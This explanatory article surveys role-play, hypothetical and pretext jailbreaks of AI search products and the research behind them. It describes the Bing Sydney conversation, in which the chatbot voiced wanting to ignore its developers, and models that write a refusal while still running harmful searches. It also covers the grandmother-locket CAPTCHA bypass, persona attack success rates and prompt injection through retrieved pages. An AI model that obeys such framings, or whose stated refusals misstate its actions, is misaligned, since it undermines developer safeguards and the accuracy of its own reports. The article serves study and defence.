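# Role-play and hypothetical jailbreaks of AI search products

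## What are AI search products, and what does it mean to jailbreak one by role-play?

An AI search product answers questions in prose using a search-integrated model, which is a language model that can query the web while answering and use what it finds. The answer usually links to its sources. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. On its own, it has no information about anything that happened after its training data ends. Search provides more recent information.

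Developers train these models to decline some requests and to avoid making unsupported claims. Since early 2023, users have found that a request that fails when stated plainly sometimes succeeds when they present it as part of a story or someone's job. Getting past a model's limits by this or any other method is called jailbreaking.

### From question to cited answer

Google's guide for website owners uses the example of a person who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model first determines whether it needs the web to answer. According to *Web search*, OpenAI's current developer guide, the model makes that choice in the main version of the tool, while an older line of search models searches before every answer.

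Next the model writes search queries, which don't have to repeat the user's words. In Google's version, called query fan-out, the model sends several related queries at once. For the lawn example, these might cover the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to prevent weeds. The search engine then returns results. In the tool that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers to developers, each result has a title, a web address and a snippet of text. OpenAI's reasoning models can then open a page, look for a passage in it and refine their searches as they read.

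All this text goes into the model's context, the text it works from as it writes. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists what the context held in Bing Chat, the chat service in its search engine. It included the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's name for its own standing instructions to the model. So the developer's rules, the user's request and text written by strangers on the web all reach the model in the same form, as words.

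Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Goes Wrong*, a study of attacks on search-integrated models, put the process into two lines:

R(q) → D = {d₁, d₂, …, dₖ}

M(q, D) → r

Here q is the user's query, R is the retrieval step, and D is the set of k pages or snippets it returns. The model M takes q and D and produces the answer r, with references to items in D. The notation leaves out the model's rewriting of the query and the earlier conversation. Both matter for role-play, because a character the user set up several messages ago can still be in the context when the model writes its next search.

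OpenAI distinguishes the inline citations in an answer, which point to the most relevant pages, from the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer. A cited statement can still be false. Microsoft called a response grounded when its input sources supported the statements in it, but sources can be wrong. In March 2023 the programmer Simon Willison (2023) recorded a harmless case in which nobody had asked Bing to role-play. Bing told users that Google had shut down its chatbot Bard, and cited a news article. The article discussed a tweet in which Bard itself had claimed to be shut down, and Bard had based that claim on a joke comment on the forum Hacker News.

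### The products in late 2026

Google Search provides such answers in AI Overviews, which summarise results on the ordinary results page, and in AI Mode, where the user can have a conversation. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* that Google opened its Gemini 4 Carbon model in AI Mode to Pro subscribers in November 2026. Previously, only Ultra subscribers could use it there. Perplexity built its service around answers with numbered citations, and Quick Online Tips' *8 Best AI Tools for Research (Free, With Real Sources)* (2026) still recommends it for quick factual questions.

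Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose programs for conversation, writing and coding. They can also search the web, but for an ordinary question they run a quick search or none.

A deep research agent plans many searches, reads the results and writes a long report. TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) lists the current agents. ChatGPT and Gemini have a mode with "deep research" in its name, while Claude and Perplexity call theirs "Research". According to Exame's *Deep research para executivos* (2026), a Brazilian guide for managers, the agent splits the question into parts, runs dozens of searches and changes course when it finds something new. This takes from a few minutes to half an hour. ChatGPT and Gemini first show a research plan that the user can edit.

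These categories overlap. Perplexity offers both quick answers and long reports, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience" in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. One brand name can therefore cover both a summary of a few snippets and an agent that reads for half an hour. A framing that works on one may well fail on the other.

### What a jailbreak bypasses

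Safety behaviour is a model's trained tendency to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Suppose a product declines to write a rhyme mocking the user's neighbour by name. The user then says that a rude parrot in a puppet show will speak the lines, and the product writes the rhyme, which still insults the neighbour by name.

Factuality behaviour is a model's trained tendency to assert only what it has grounds for, correct false premises and cite real sources. If a user asks why the Eiffel Tower grows taller in winter, a properly working product explains that iron shrinks in the cold and that the tower is tallest in summer. The user might then ask the product to play a tour guide who is never wrong. If it confidently explains the winter growth and links to a page about the tower that contains no such claim, the role-play has bypassed its factuality behaviour, even though no safety rule was involved.

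A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to withhold. Both examples are jailbreaks by this definition, although common usage is often narrower. Willison's definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, covers only attacks on the safety filters built into the models, so it would exclude the tour guide example. The wider definition suits search products because people use them to find facts with sources. In 2023, Microsoft developed separate measurements for jailbreaks, harmful content and ungrounded content in Bing.

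The definition includes the word "configured" because training is only one of the barriers. Bing also ran classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful text in a user's prompt or in the model's response. A flag could block the answer or send the user to ordinary search results, so a jailbreak of the whole product has to get past the classifiers too.

Many bad answers involve no jailbreak. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, a 2025 conference paper, Luo, Peng and colleagues tested seven AI search engines then in public use and found that they frequently gave answers containing malicious web addresses even when the query was benign. Measuring what role-play adds therefore requires knowing how often the same request goes wrong without it.

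Harmful content can also appear in the answer (response risk) or on a page that the answer cites (citation risk). Ou and colleagues count a combined risk when both occur. A polite and careful answer can still link to a dangerous page, and a tester who reads only the answer will miss it. Researchers usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a study counts as successful jailbreaks by its own criterion. Many use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers, to decide which attempts succeeded.

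### When the web page is the attacker

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but normally the victim in a prompt injection against a search product, where the hostile instructions come from a web page. The blog Second Thoughts gives the example of a person who pastes financial data into a chatbot for help with a tax form. The chatbot searches the web and retrieves an innocent-looking page of tax advice, and text on that page causes it to send the data to a criminal. The attack is possible because the page enters the same context as the user's request and the developer's rules.

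Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", defines it slightly differently. He requires an application that joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somebody else, according to a quotation on maxime.sh. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, gives the example of a translation tool that is instructed by its developer to translate the user's text into French, but the user types a command to do something else. Under his definition, then, an injection can come from the user as well as from a web page.

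Standard catalogues further blur the distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection. The security company Pillar Security points out that both OWASP's list of top risks for language models and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A published figure for "prompt injection" may therefore include jailbreaks, so the reader has to check who wrote the hostile text. The difference also matters for defence, because a filter that strips commands out of retrieved pages does not block a role-play prompt typed by the user.

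### Characters, imagined cases and claimed jobs

Role-play framing asks the model to act as a character or professional whose role seems to permit the answer. Hypothetical framing presents the request as fiction, a thought experiment or an imagined case. A professional pretext presents the request as needed for teaching, research or other legitimate work. Developers train models to follow instructions, and each of these framings gives the model a setting in which the answer looks appropriate. In a search product, the setting can affect what the model searches for as well as what it writes.

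Researchers do not always distinguish between the labels. Ou and colleagues use "role play" for any identity, context or scenario that conceals the intent of a search, such as a legal adviser or a cybersecurity analyst. It is useful to sort such cases by whether the model or the user is supposed to hold the job. Asking the model to act as a lawyer is role-play, while claiming to be a lawyer is a professional pretext, though the claim may be true.

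None of this is suspect in itself. Microsoft listed jokes, poems and stories among Bing's uses, and the system usually fulfilled creative requests. A novelist might need a swindler who lies well, and a teacher might need false headlines for a lesson on misinformation. The model cannot check who is asking, and two people with opposite purposes can send identical prompts.

The most workable test is therefore whether the output would still do what the developer wanted to prevent if someone took it out of the role-play or hypothetical. A finished letter asking a real bank's customers for their passwords would work as fraud even if it was written for a novel, whereas a swindler's patter would only give the reader a scene. Similarly, clearly labelled false headlines can help a class, but the same headlines with real-looking citations and no label would mislead whoever found them next. Because the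 test considers the output and not the user's motive, an honest teacher can jailbreak a product by accident. Some requests are still hard to classify, such as a thriller writer's request for technical detail that experts would find believable.

### Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft released the new Bing to testers in February 2023, and strange conversations reached the press within days. In the best known, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked with the chatbot for two hours. Pringle (2023), in *‘I want to be alive 😈’*, described the exchange for Fortune. Roose asked whether the chatbot had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a hidden, repressed part of the personality. It asked him not to judge it, then wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, and to ignore the Bing team. It listed destructive acts the shadow self might commit, including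 hacking websites and generating false content. Later it said its name was Sydney, the developers' code name for the project, declared its love for Roose and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage.

WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), an NPR report, describes how Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then went back to declaring its love.

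Roose's question was a mild form of hypothetical framing, since it invited the model to describe an imagined self. It is less clear whether the result was a jailbreak, because he obtained no working instructions for anything, only a manner that Microsoft had not wanted. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist*, quoted the company's explanation that the model at times reflects the tone of the questions. Sean McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, made much the same point by comparing the conversation to improvised theatre. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* records that Microsoft limited chats to five questions per session and fifty per day. The company soon began to loosen the caps. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president at Microsoft, told NPR that there had been a handful of such cases in a test that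 had by then grown to a million people. Mehdi had an interest in saying so, but news reports of single conversations cannot show how common the problem was either.

The CAPTCHA episode that autumn is a clearer case because the same request first failed and then succeeded. A CAPTCHA is a picture of distorted characters that websites use to keep automated programs out. Dark Reading's *Bing Chat LLM Tricked Into Circumventing CAPTCHA Filter* (2023) reports that Denis Shiryaev, a user of the social network X, showed one to Bing Chat and asked it to read the text. Bing Chat identified the picture as a CAPTCHA and declined. Shiryaev then pasted it onto a photograph of hands holding a locket, and said that the locket came from his late grandmother and that the text was a private code they shared. Bing Chat offered its condolences and read the characters correctly. The OECD's *Bing Chat Exploited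 to Distribute Malware and Bypass CAPTCHA Safeguards* (2023), an entry in its register of AI incidents, treats the trick as a direct misuse of the system.

The initial refusal is good evidence that Bing Chat was meant to withhold the answer, so this was a jailbreak. The method is harder to classify. Shiryaev didn't give the model a character to play or ask it to imagine anything. He lied about what the picture was and why he wanted the text, which makes the method a pretext, though a family rather than a professional one. Reporters didn't trace the failure in either episode to a page that Bing had retrieved, and a chat model with no search engine attached could have given the same answers.

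## Why does pretending get a model past its own rules?

Neither Bing Chat episode depended on search, so an explanation has to start with the language model. A prominent one, proposed by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) in *Jailbroken*, is that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

### Two weaknesses of safety training

Developers first train a chat model to predict text (pretraining), then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt creates competing objectives when the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way.

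Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the quantity that developers maximise in training. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, it had roughly this form:

score from human preferences − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to the pretraining text)

The developer chooses the weights β and γ so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. Only the preference score can reward a refusal. The other two terms pull the model towards the wording the earlier model would have produced, even during safety training.

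The effect builds up as the model writes. An instruction about tone or format can make the opening words of a refusal less likely. Once the model has begun an answer, its pretraining makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. Wei and colleagues checked that the content of the instructions mattered. In their 2023 test, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 8 of 32 requests when the instructions discouraged refusals, and to none when they were inverted to encourage apologies.

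Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to carry out a kind of request that its safety training never covered. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 could follow requests written in a computer encoding, and it answered some harmful ones that it refused in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoding, so GPT-4's greater ability had created a new vulnerability.

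In the same tests, the most successful role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude specifically against harmful role-play, since the model refused even a harmless control question inside those prompts. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other kind of attack worked on Claude.

Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of these commercial models, so they could confirm their account only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called that account a hypothesis and noted that researchers did not yet have a good understanding of why safeguards fail.

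### Characters, stories and jobs

In the puppet-show example, the instructions to play the rude parrot compete with the model's training to refuse, because apologising and changing the subject would break character. Wei and colleagues gave a similar explanation for DAN, a role-play prompt that circulated widely at the time. They argued that its dense instructions about the character exploited the model's training to follow instructions. Mismatched generalisation may also contribute, because pretraining text contains many rude characters, while safety training probably consists mostly of direct requests to an assistant.

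Fiction also has to be realistic. If a user asks for a scene in which a butler explains how he faked his alibi, a butler who won't explain makes a bad scene. Crime fiction also describes nearly every offence, and a model that has learned to refuse plain questions may not apply that lesson to dialogue in a novel.

Developers want their models to help students and researchers, and a professional pretext sets that goal against the model's safety rules. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes the use of phrases such as "for educational purposes" as a case of competing objectives, because they strengthen the pull towards helping and so weaken the safety constraint by comparison.

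Such accounts are easy to construct after the fact, and the same failure can often fit both ideas. *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence to tell them apart. The researchers reworded 50 harmful requests as a curious learner's questions and tried them on 22 models. With GPT-5 as the judge model, the rewording succeeded on 96% of requests to each of GPT-4o (a 2024 model), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4. An older method that orders the model to play a role succeeded on between 0% and 10% of requests to the same three models. Labelling the questions as hypothetical or as part of a film made little difference, and sometimes they worked about as well with no label.

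If the label adds so little, the questions probably succeed because they resemble ordinary educational ones that safety training does not teach models to refuse, which is closer to mismatched generalisation. The refusals also support this explanation. The researchers wrote harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as one about baking a cake in the shape of a bomb. Several models refused these around 20 percentage points more often than the disguised harmful requests, which suggests that vocabulary triggers many refusals. The comparison is rough because the researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so an answer that opened with an apology and then helped would count as a refusal.

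### Personas at odds with a truthful assistant

In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots long biographies of invented people with untrustworthy traits and had the models answer, in character, 40 questions about physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud. To test how much the character itself matters, they compared the full biography with weaker versions of the same idea on two models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows how many of the 40 questions got a harmful answer, including answers with a warning.

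| What the model received | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini-1.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1 | 0 |
| An ordinary name to play | 4 to 5 | 13 to 14 |
| The name of an invented villain | 2 to 27 | 27 to 31 |
| A villain's full biography | 38 | 40 |

The bottom row is not perfectly comparable with the others, since each villain with a biography answered only the ten questions in its own field, but the differences are still large. An ordinary name hardly affected GPT-3.5-turbo, so pretending to be someone was not enough by itself. Some villains' names worked without any description, presumably because the training text links such names with villains.

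Collu and colleagues later automated the attack and got harmful answers to 39 of the 40 questions from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and to all 40 from GPT-4.1-mini, released in 2025. Each question got 20 attempts and counted as a success if one of them worked, so individual attempts succeeded less consistently than these figures suggest. The researchers tried only two questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, and the attack worked for both questions on both models. DeepSeek's website sometimes displayed a harmful answer and then replaced it with a refusal, which suggests that a separate filter checks the model's output.

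The paper assumes that a model blends many personalities and that safety training has attached good behaviour to only one of them, the truthful assistant. Its results are consistent with this assumption, but they cover only the models' outputs, not their internal workings. Models also tended to abandon the persona when a harmful request became too explicit, so adopting it had not completely removed their safety behaviour.

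### Stories written by another model

A persona takes some effort to write, but a small model can learn to produce fictional framings in bulk. For *Jailbreak Mimicry*, Ntais (2025) trained one on 529 examples and tested it on 200 new harmful requests, with one attempt at each. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the requests when they were asked directly and 81.0% when they were placed in a story or similar setting. The same framings succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Llama 3 and 66.5% to GPT-4, both from before 2025, and on 33.0% to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

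The 81% success rate partly reflects tuning, since every training example had already worked on GPT-OSS-20B. Framings from a model without this training succeeded on 12.0% of requests, and human-written attacks on 45.2%. An arbitrary story therefore works much less often than a well-chosen one. Success also varied by subject, with GPT-OSS-20B answering 93% of the 72 hacking requests but 56% of the 27 about physical violence. For Llama 3, Ntais also counted as successes harmful answers that a filter deleted at the end, because a user could read them first.

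### When honest and harmful requests look the same

In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 detect harmful requests. Each model first acted as a filter, rating requests from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless) and letting through those that scored at least 2. A prompt that openly told the model to drop its rules almost never passed. Harmful requests passed 50% of the time when framed as work on a novel and 53% when framed as material for corporate security training.

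Without the filter, the novel framing drew unsafe answers to an average of 54% of 100 harmful requests, and the training pretext to 16%. How well fiction works as a jailbreak depends heavily on the model. The novel framing succeeded on 88% of requests to DeepSeek V3, 74% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 26% to GPT-5 and 1% to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

Xu and colleagues then built two versions of a prompt meant to resemble everyday requests for help. On average, these drew unsafe answers to 95% and 91% of the same 100 requests, compared with 61% for the best of eight older methods. They suspect that the resemblance explains the success, but acknowledge that they haven't shown this, because they tested the prompts only as a whole. Their judge model also counted an answer as unsafe if it contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse, so some of these answers may not be of practical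 use.

Better wording analysis cannot help when an honest user and a malicious user send the same text. Call that text x. The best that a rule based on x alone can do is refuse when

P(malicious | x) × harm from answering > P(honest | x) × cost of refusing

where P(malicious | x) is the share of people sending x who mean harm. Developers rarely know that share, and people weigh the two costs differently. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people about seven ambiguous requests. One came from a user who wanted a list of common scams to check whether their parents had fallen for one: 54% favoured an answer and 14% a refusal. Another user had heard that someone made a bomb in a school laboratory and asked how. Here 13% favoured an answer and 66% a refusal.

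### What changes inside the model

Researchers can study models with public weights more closely because they can read the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each piece of text. A pattern of activations that accompanies harmful answers doesn't necessarily cause them, but if researchers alter the pattern and the answers change, they have evidence that it does.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as the models played 275 roles and as they answered normally. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the normal assistant. The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it measures how close the model is to its usual character. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were near the assistant's end, and roles such as ghost and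 bard were near the other.

The team then tried persona jailbreaks, and the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the questions, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without a persona. Pushing the activations towards the assistant's end of the direction cut the harmful share considerably, which is causal evidence that this direction affects whether the models give harmful answers.

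Their evidence about drifting away from the assistant is weaker. They had models play a role in one exchange, then asked them a harmful question in the next. Harmful answers were more common when the first reply lay further from the assistant end of the axis, but the correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing a demon also gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though the two roles lay about equally far from the assistant.

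A persona might work by hiding the danger, so that the model no longer distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested this in three model families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and presented both plainly and inside a role-play. At a given point in the text, let r be the average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless requests when they stand alone, and let δ be the same difference inside the role-play. Their score is essentially

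ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

where ⟨δ, r⟩ is the inner product, which measures how far δ points along r. A score near 1 means that the distinction has kept its strength in that direction, and a score near 0 means that little of it remains.

When role-play overcame a refusal, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong in the model's activations at the words of the request but weakened where the answer begins. The information about harm was still present but apparently had less influence on the response. That measurement is a correlation, but when Chowdhury and colleagues reversed selected changes that the role-play had made to the activations, refusals returned. This fits competing objectives better than mismatched generalisation, at least where the harmful request is stated openly. They also found that a persona, scenario or closing instruction that had little effect alone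 could have a considerable effect in combination.

A separate question is whether a model that plays an infallible tour guide represents the guide's errors as true. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The classifier still worked on basic science questions, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's subject, labelling false answers as true. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero.

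In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the representation flipped back and forth as each side spoke. It changed much less after openly fictional stories, which suggests that role-play and hypothetical framing may work differently, although Lampinen and colleagues tried only two stories. They did not establish that the altered representation causes false answers. They measured it while the model was processing an answer they had supplied.

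In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found a shallower effect. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and examined false claims that each character would have accepted. Prompting alone made the model adopt the character's identity in every test, but its representation of truth changed little. Training it further on 300 in-character examples moved the claims by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 marks typical falsehoods and 1 marks typical truths. The claims still scored higher than other falsehoods that the character would have rejected.

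The two results may be compatible. Lampinen and colleagues used long conversations, partly about the model itself, while Sturgeon and colleagues mostly tested claims about the outside world after a description of a character. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as role-play, not a deeper change of belief. They also warn that this kind of classifier could fail as a lie detector when a model is in character.

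### Why refusing all fiction is a poor answer

A developer could respond by training models to refuse characters and stories altogether. Claude v1.3 came close to this in 2023, but it also refused the harmless control question. The protection was limited, because other attacks still worked. A ban on fiction would also have missed the learner's questions that Luo, Wang and colleagues wrote, many of which needed no fictional label.

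Restricting role-play and fiction mainly hurts honest users. These include novelists and teachers, but Collu and colleagues point out that people also assign roles to a model to improve the style and accuracy of ordinary answers. Most requests for role-play or fiction are almost certainly legitimate, although none of these studies measured the share.

The share of fictional requests that are attacks matters because, when attacks are rare, a filter can refuse far more honest requests than attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that one fictional request in 1,000 is an attack, and that a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly refuses 5% of honest requests. Out of 100,000 fictional requests, it would stop 90 attacks and refuse 4,995 honest requests, about 55 for each attack stopped. Refusing all fiction would stop the remaining ten attacks but also refuse another 94,905 honest requests.

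In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 66% of respondents said a model had refused a request they considered legitimate, though the survey does not show how often this happens.

A model can also help with part of a request. It can write the butler's confession and leave the method vague, or explain how to recognise a scam without drafting one. When Lu and colleagues steered their models back towards the assistant persona, the models usually did this, giving a harmless answer to the question.

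## What does web search change once the model accepts the pretext?

A chat model that accepts a pretext can write only from memory, while a search-integrated model also searches the web. Searching adds steps where the pretext can influence the model and where the developer can catch it. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) divides the process into four stages: writing the query, retrieving pages, reading them and answering.

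As a harmless example, suppose a magicians' club runs a search product and has configured it not to explain how stage tricks work. A user asks how magicians saw a person in half, and the product declines. The user then says they are writing a play and asks it to speak as a retired magician teaching the trick to an apprentice. This time it agrees. If it then explains the trick accurately, the jailbreak has worked.

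The main studies of these stages used direct harmful requests. None tested role-play, so applying their results to framed requests is an inference.

### Writing the query

To play the retired magician, the model needs facts, so it writes a search query. The play and the apprentice add little to a search, and the model may leave them out and search only for how the sawing trick works. That query is the question the product declined, without the pretext. A check on outgoing queries could therefore catch what a check on the user's message missed.

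The model might instead search separately for the history of the trick, the size of the box and the training of the assistant. Each query looks harmless by itself, but according to *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on training safer search agents, such queries can combine into a harmful answer. A check would therefore have to consider all the queries together with the user's request.

How a model searches depends partly on how it learned to search. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search is Unsafe*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained two small models from 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. The models earned rewards for correct final answers in the right format, regardless of whether a query was harmful.

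The researchers then gave the models 299 harmful requests. A judge model rated how strongly each response refused, how harmless the response was and how harmless each query was. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest.

Search training did not weaken Qwen's refusals. When searching a local copy of Wikipedia, the search-trained model scored 92.5 for refusal, compared with 91.8 for the original model. After refusing, it often ran a safe search, such as one for the legal consequences of a crime rather than how to commit it. But 18.7% of its Wikipedia searches and 23.4% of its web searches were harmful.

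The results were much worse when Yang and colleagues made the model search before it could refuse. After a single forced search of Wikipedia, Qwen's refusal score fell to 71.8, and the safety score of its queries fell from 72.3 to 22.7. Its first query was also closer in meaning to the harmful request, with average similarity rising from 0.62 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. Ten forced searches lowered the refusal score further, to 61.7.

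Yang and colleagues report the overall damage as a normalised drop:

safety drop = (S_normal − S_forced) / (S_normal − S_floor) × 100%

S_normal is the search-trained model's usual score, and S_forced is its score when it has to search first. S_floor is the score of a version that had the same search training but not the earlier training to follow instructions and refuse. A drop of 0% means forcing the search did not change the score, and 100% means the model became as unsafe as the version without that earlier training.

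By this measure, refusal fell by up to 60.0% and answer safety by up to 82.5%. Both maximums come from Qwen with ten forced searches, the first on the web and the second on Wikipedia:

refusal: (91.1 − 62.1) / (91.1 − 42.8) = 60.0%

answer safety: (89.5 − 50.9) / (89.5 − 42.7) = 82.5%

The refusal score fell by 29 points, about a third of its starting value, so the 60% figure does not mean that 60% of refusals disappeared. The formula helps compare models with different floors, but a higher floor makes the same fall in points look larger.

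Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to competing objectives, since one kind of training favours refusing and the other favours searching until an answer turns up. Another explanation is that any forced opening would prevent a refusal. They tested this by making Qwen begin by agreeing to help, but its refusal score fell only to between 79.9 and 85.1, so searching first weakened refusals more than agreeing first did. They could not tell how much of the harmful material came from the retrieved pages and how much from the model's memory.

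Yang and colleagues describe their method as one that everyday users could reproduce, but it requires control over the model's standing instructions or the start of its reply, and users of a finished search product usually have neither. Role-play might have a similar effect without that control, because a character such as a researcher would naturally look things up before speaking, but they did not test this.

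### A refusal in words and a search in practice

A model can also refuse in its text and search anyway. When Yang and colleagues made Qwen write a short refusal and then search immediately, its answer safety fell from 89.5 to 70.9 but its refusal score stayed at 92.5, so counting refusals alone would have missed the decline.

In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy tested whether seven small open-weight models would fetch a page when given a harmful request, a relevant web address and a tool for opening it. In 33.6% of the cases where a model opened the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Developers therefore have to monitor searches and page fetches directly, because the text of the reply doesn't reliably show whether they happened.

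In the same experiment, the action a request asked for affected the decision to fetch a page more than its subject or level of detail did. The researchers replaced or removed each of these parts. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one raised the rate of fetching by 19 percentage points on average. Neutralising the subject changed it by 8 points, and removing the demand for detail changed it by 7. In a further test that kept the dangerous subject but asked for a protective, educational, fact-checking or counter-messaging task, six of the seven models opened the page at least 99.7% of the time.

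In the stand-in, the model would probably open the page if asked to research the trick for a lesson on theatre history. A professional pretext provides that kind of purpose. But the educational tasks in the experiment really were educational, so opening the page was the right decision. The result shows that these models respond strongly to the stated purpose, but not how often they accept a false one.

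Keeping the model from opening the page would not be enough to prevent harmful answers either. One of the models, Mistral-7B, opened the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but when it didn't open the page, it still gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time.

### Finding the pages

For the sawing trick, the search engine might return a history of the illusion, a hobbyist's complete explanation and an appeal from a magicians' society to keep the method secret. It matches pages to the query, which is its only information about the user's purpose. The pretext therefore hides little at this stage beyond what it already kept out of the query.

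The obvious check is to filter each page before it reaches the model. A filter that applied the club's rule could block the hobbyist's explanation, but it would let through the society's appeal because the appeal reveals nothing.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues tested such a filter on real web pages. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 relevant pages, and a judge model rated each page on a five-step scale from opposing the harmful act to directly enabling it. They then ran Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on a larger pool of 1,498 pages. It flagged 39.4% of the most enabling pages and 18.8% of the most opposed, and passed about three quarters of the pool. The filter missed many enabling pages, but it was often right to pass the others, since a page can be relevant to a crime without containing anything dangerous.

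The hobbyist's page would also create a citation risk, since the old magician could stay vague about the method and still link to it.

### Safe pages, unsafe answers

Even with a perfect page filter, retrieved text could make a model less safe, according to the results in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025). In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. The paper tested eleven models from 2023 and 2024 on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved markedly less safely with the paragraphs.

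Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on its own and to 9.2% when given Wikipedia paragraphs. Unsafe paragraphs caused little of this increase. Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained unsafe material, and Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when the whole set was safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose much less, from 0.3% to 0.7% with safe paragraphs. Gemma-7B also looked safe, mainly because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs it received.

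An and colleagues read a sample of the cases in which safe paragraphs led to unsafe answers. Sometimes the model repurposed the information, for example by using an account of how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting it. At other times it added its own knowledge, even though it had been instructed to use only the documents. In the stand-in example, the model might turn a history of the sawing trick into a lesson for the apprentice and fill the gaps with its own knowledge.

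They suspect that the model treats the task as summarising sources, which its safety training did not cover. This would be another case of mismatched generalisation, but they did not test the explanation.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar shift from judging safety to putting information together. The paper compares models without search to the same models using Wikipedia or the web. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, refused 75% of one set of harmful tasks without search, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with the web, depending on the software that ran the searches. Extra instructions to consider ethics before searching and before answering raised the two web figures to 73% and 68%, respectively.

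In further tests on a small Llama model, a single retrieved document caused most of the change. More documents and more rounds of searching added little, and more accurate retrieval did not make the model less safe. Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its amount or accuracy.

### How the page reaches the model

Nawal and colleagues gave the same pages to eight models in different ways to separate the effect of reading a page from the effect of fetching it. The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters and came from five families, all released in 2024 or early 2025. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

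| How the model received the page | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| The model fetched it in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| The researchers pasted its text into the prompt | 2.47 |
| The model fetched it first, and the harmful request came in the next message | 2.44 |

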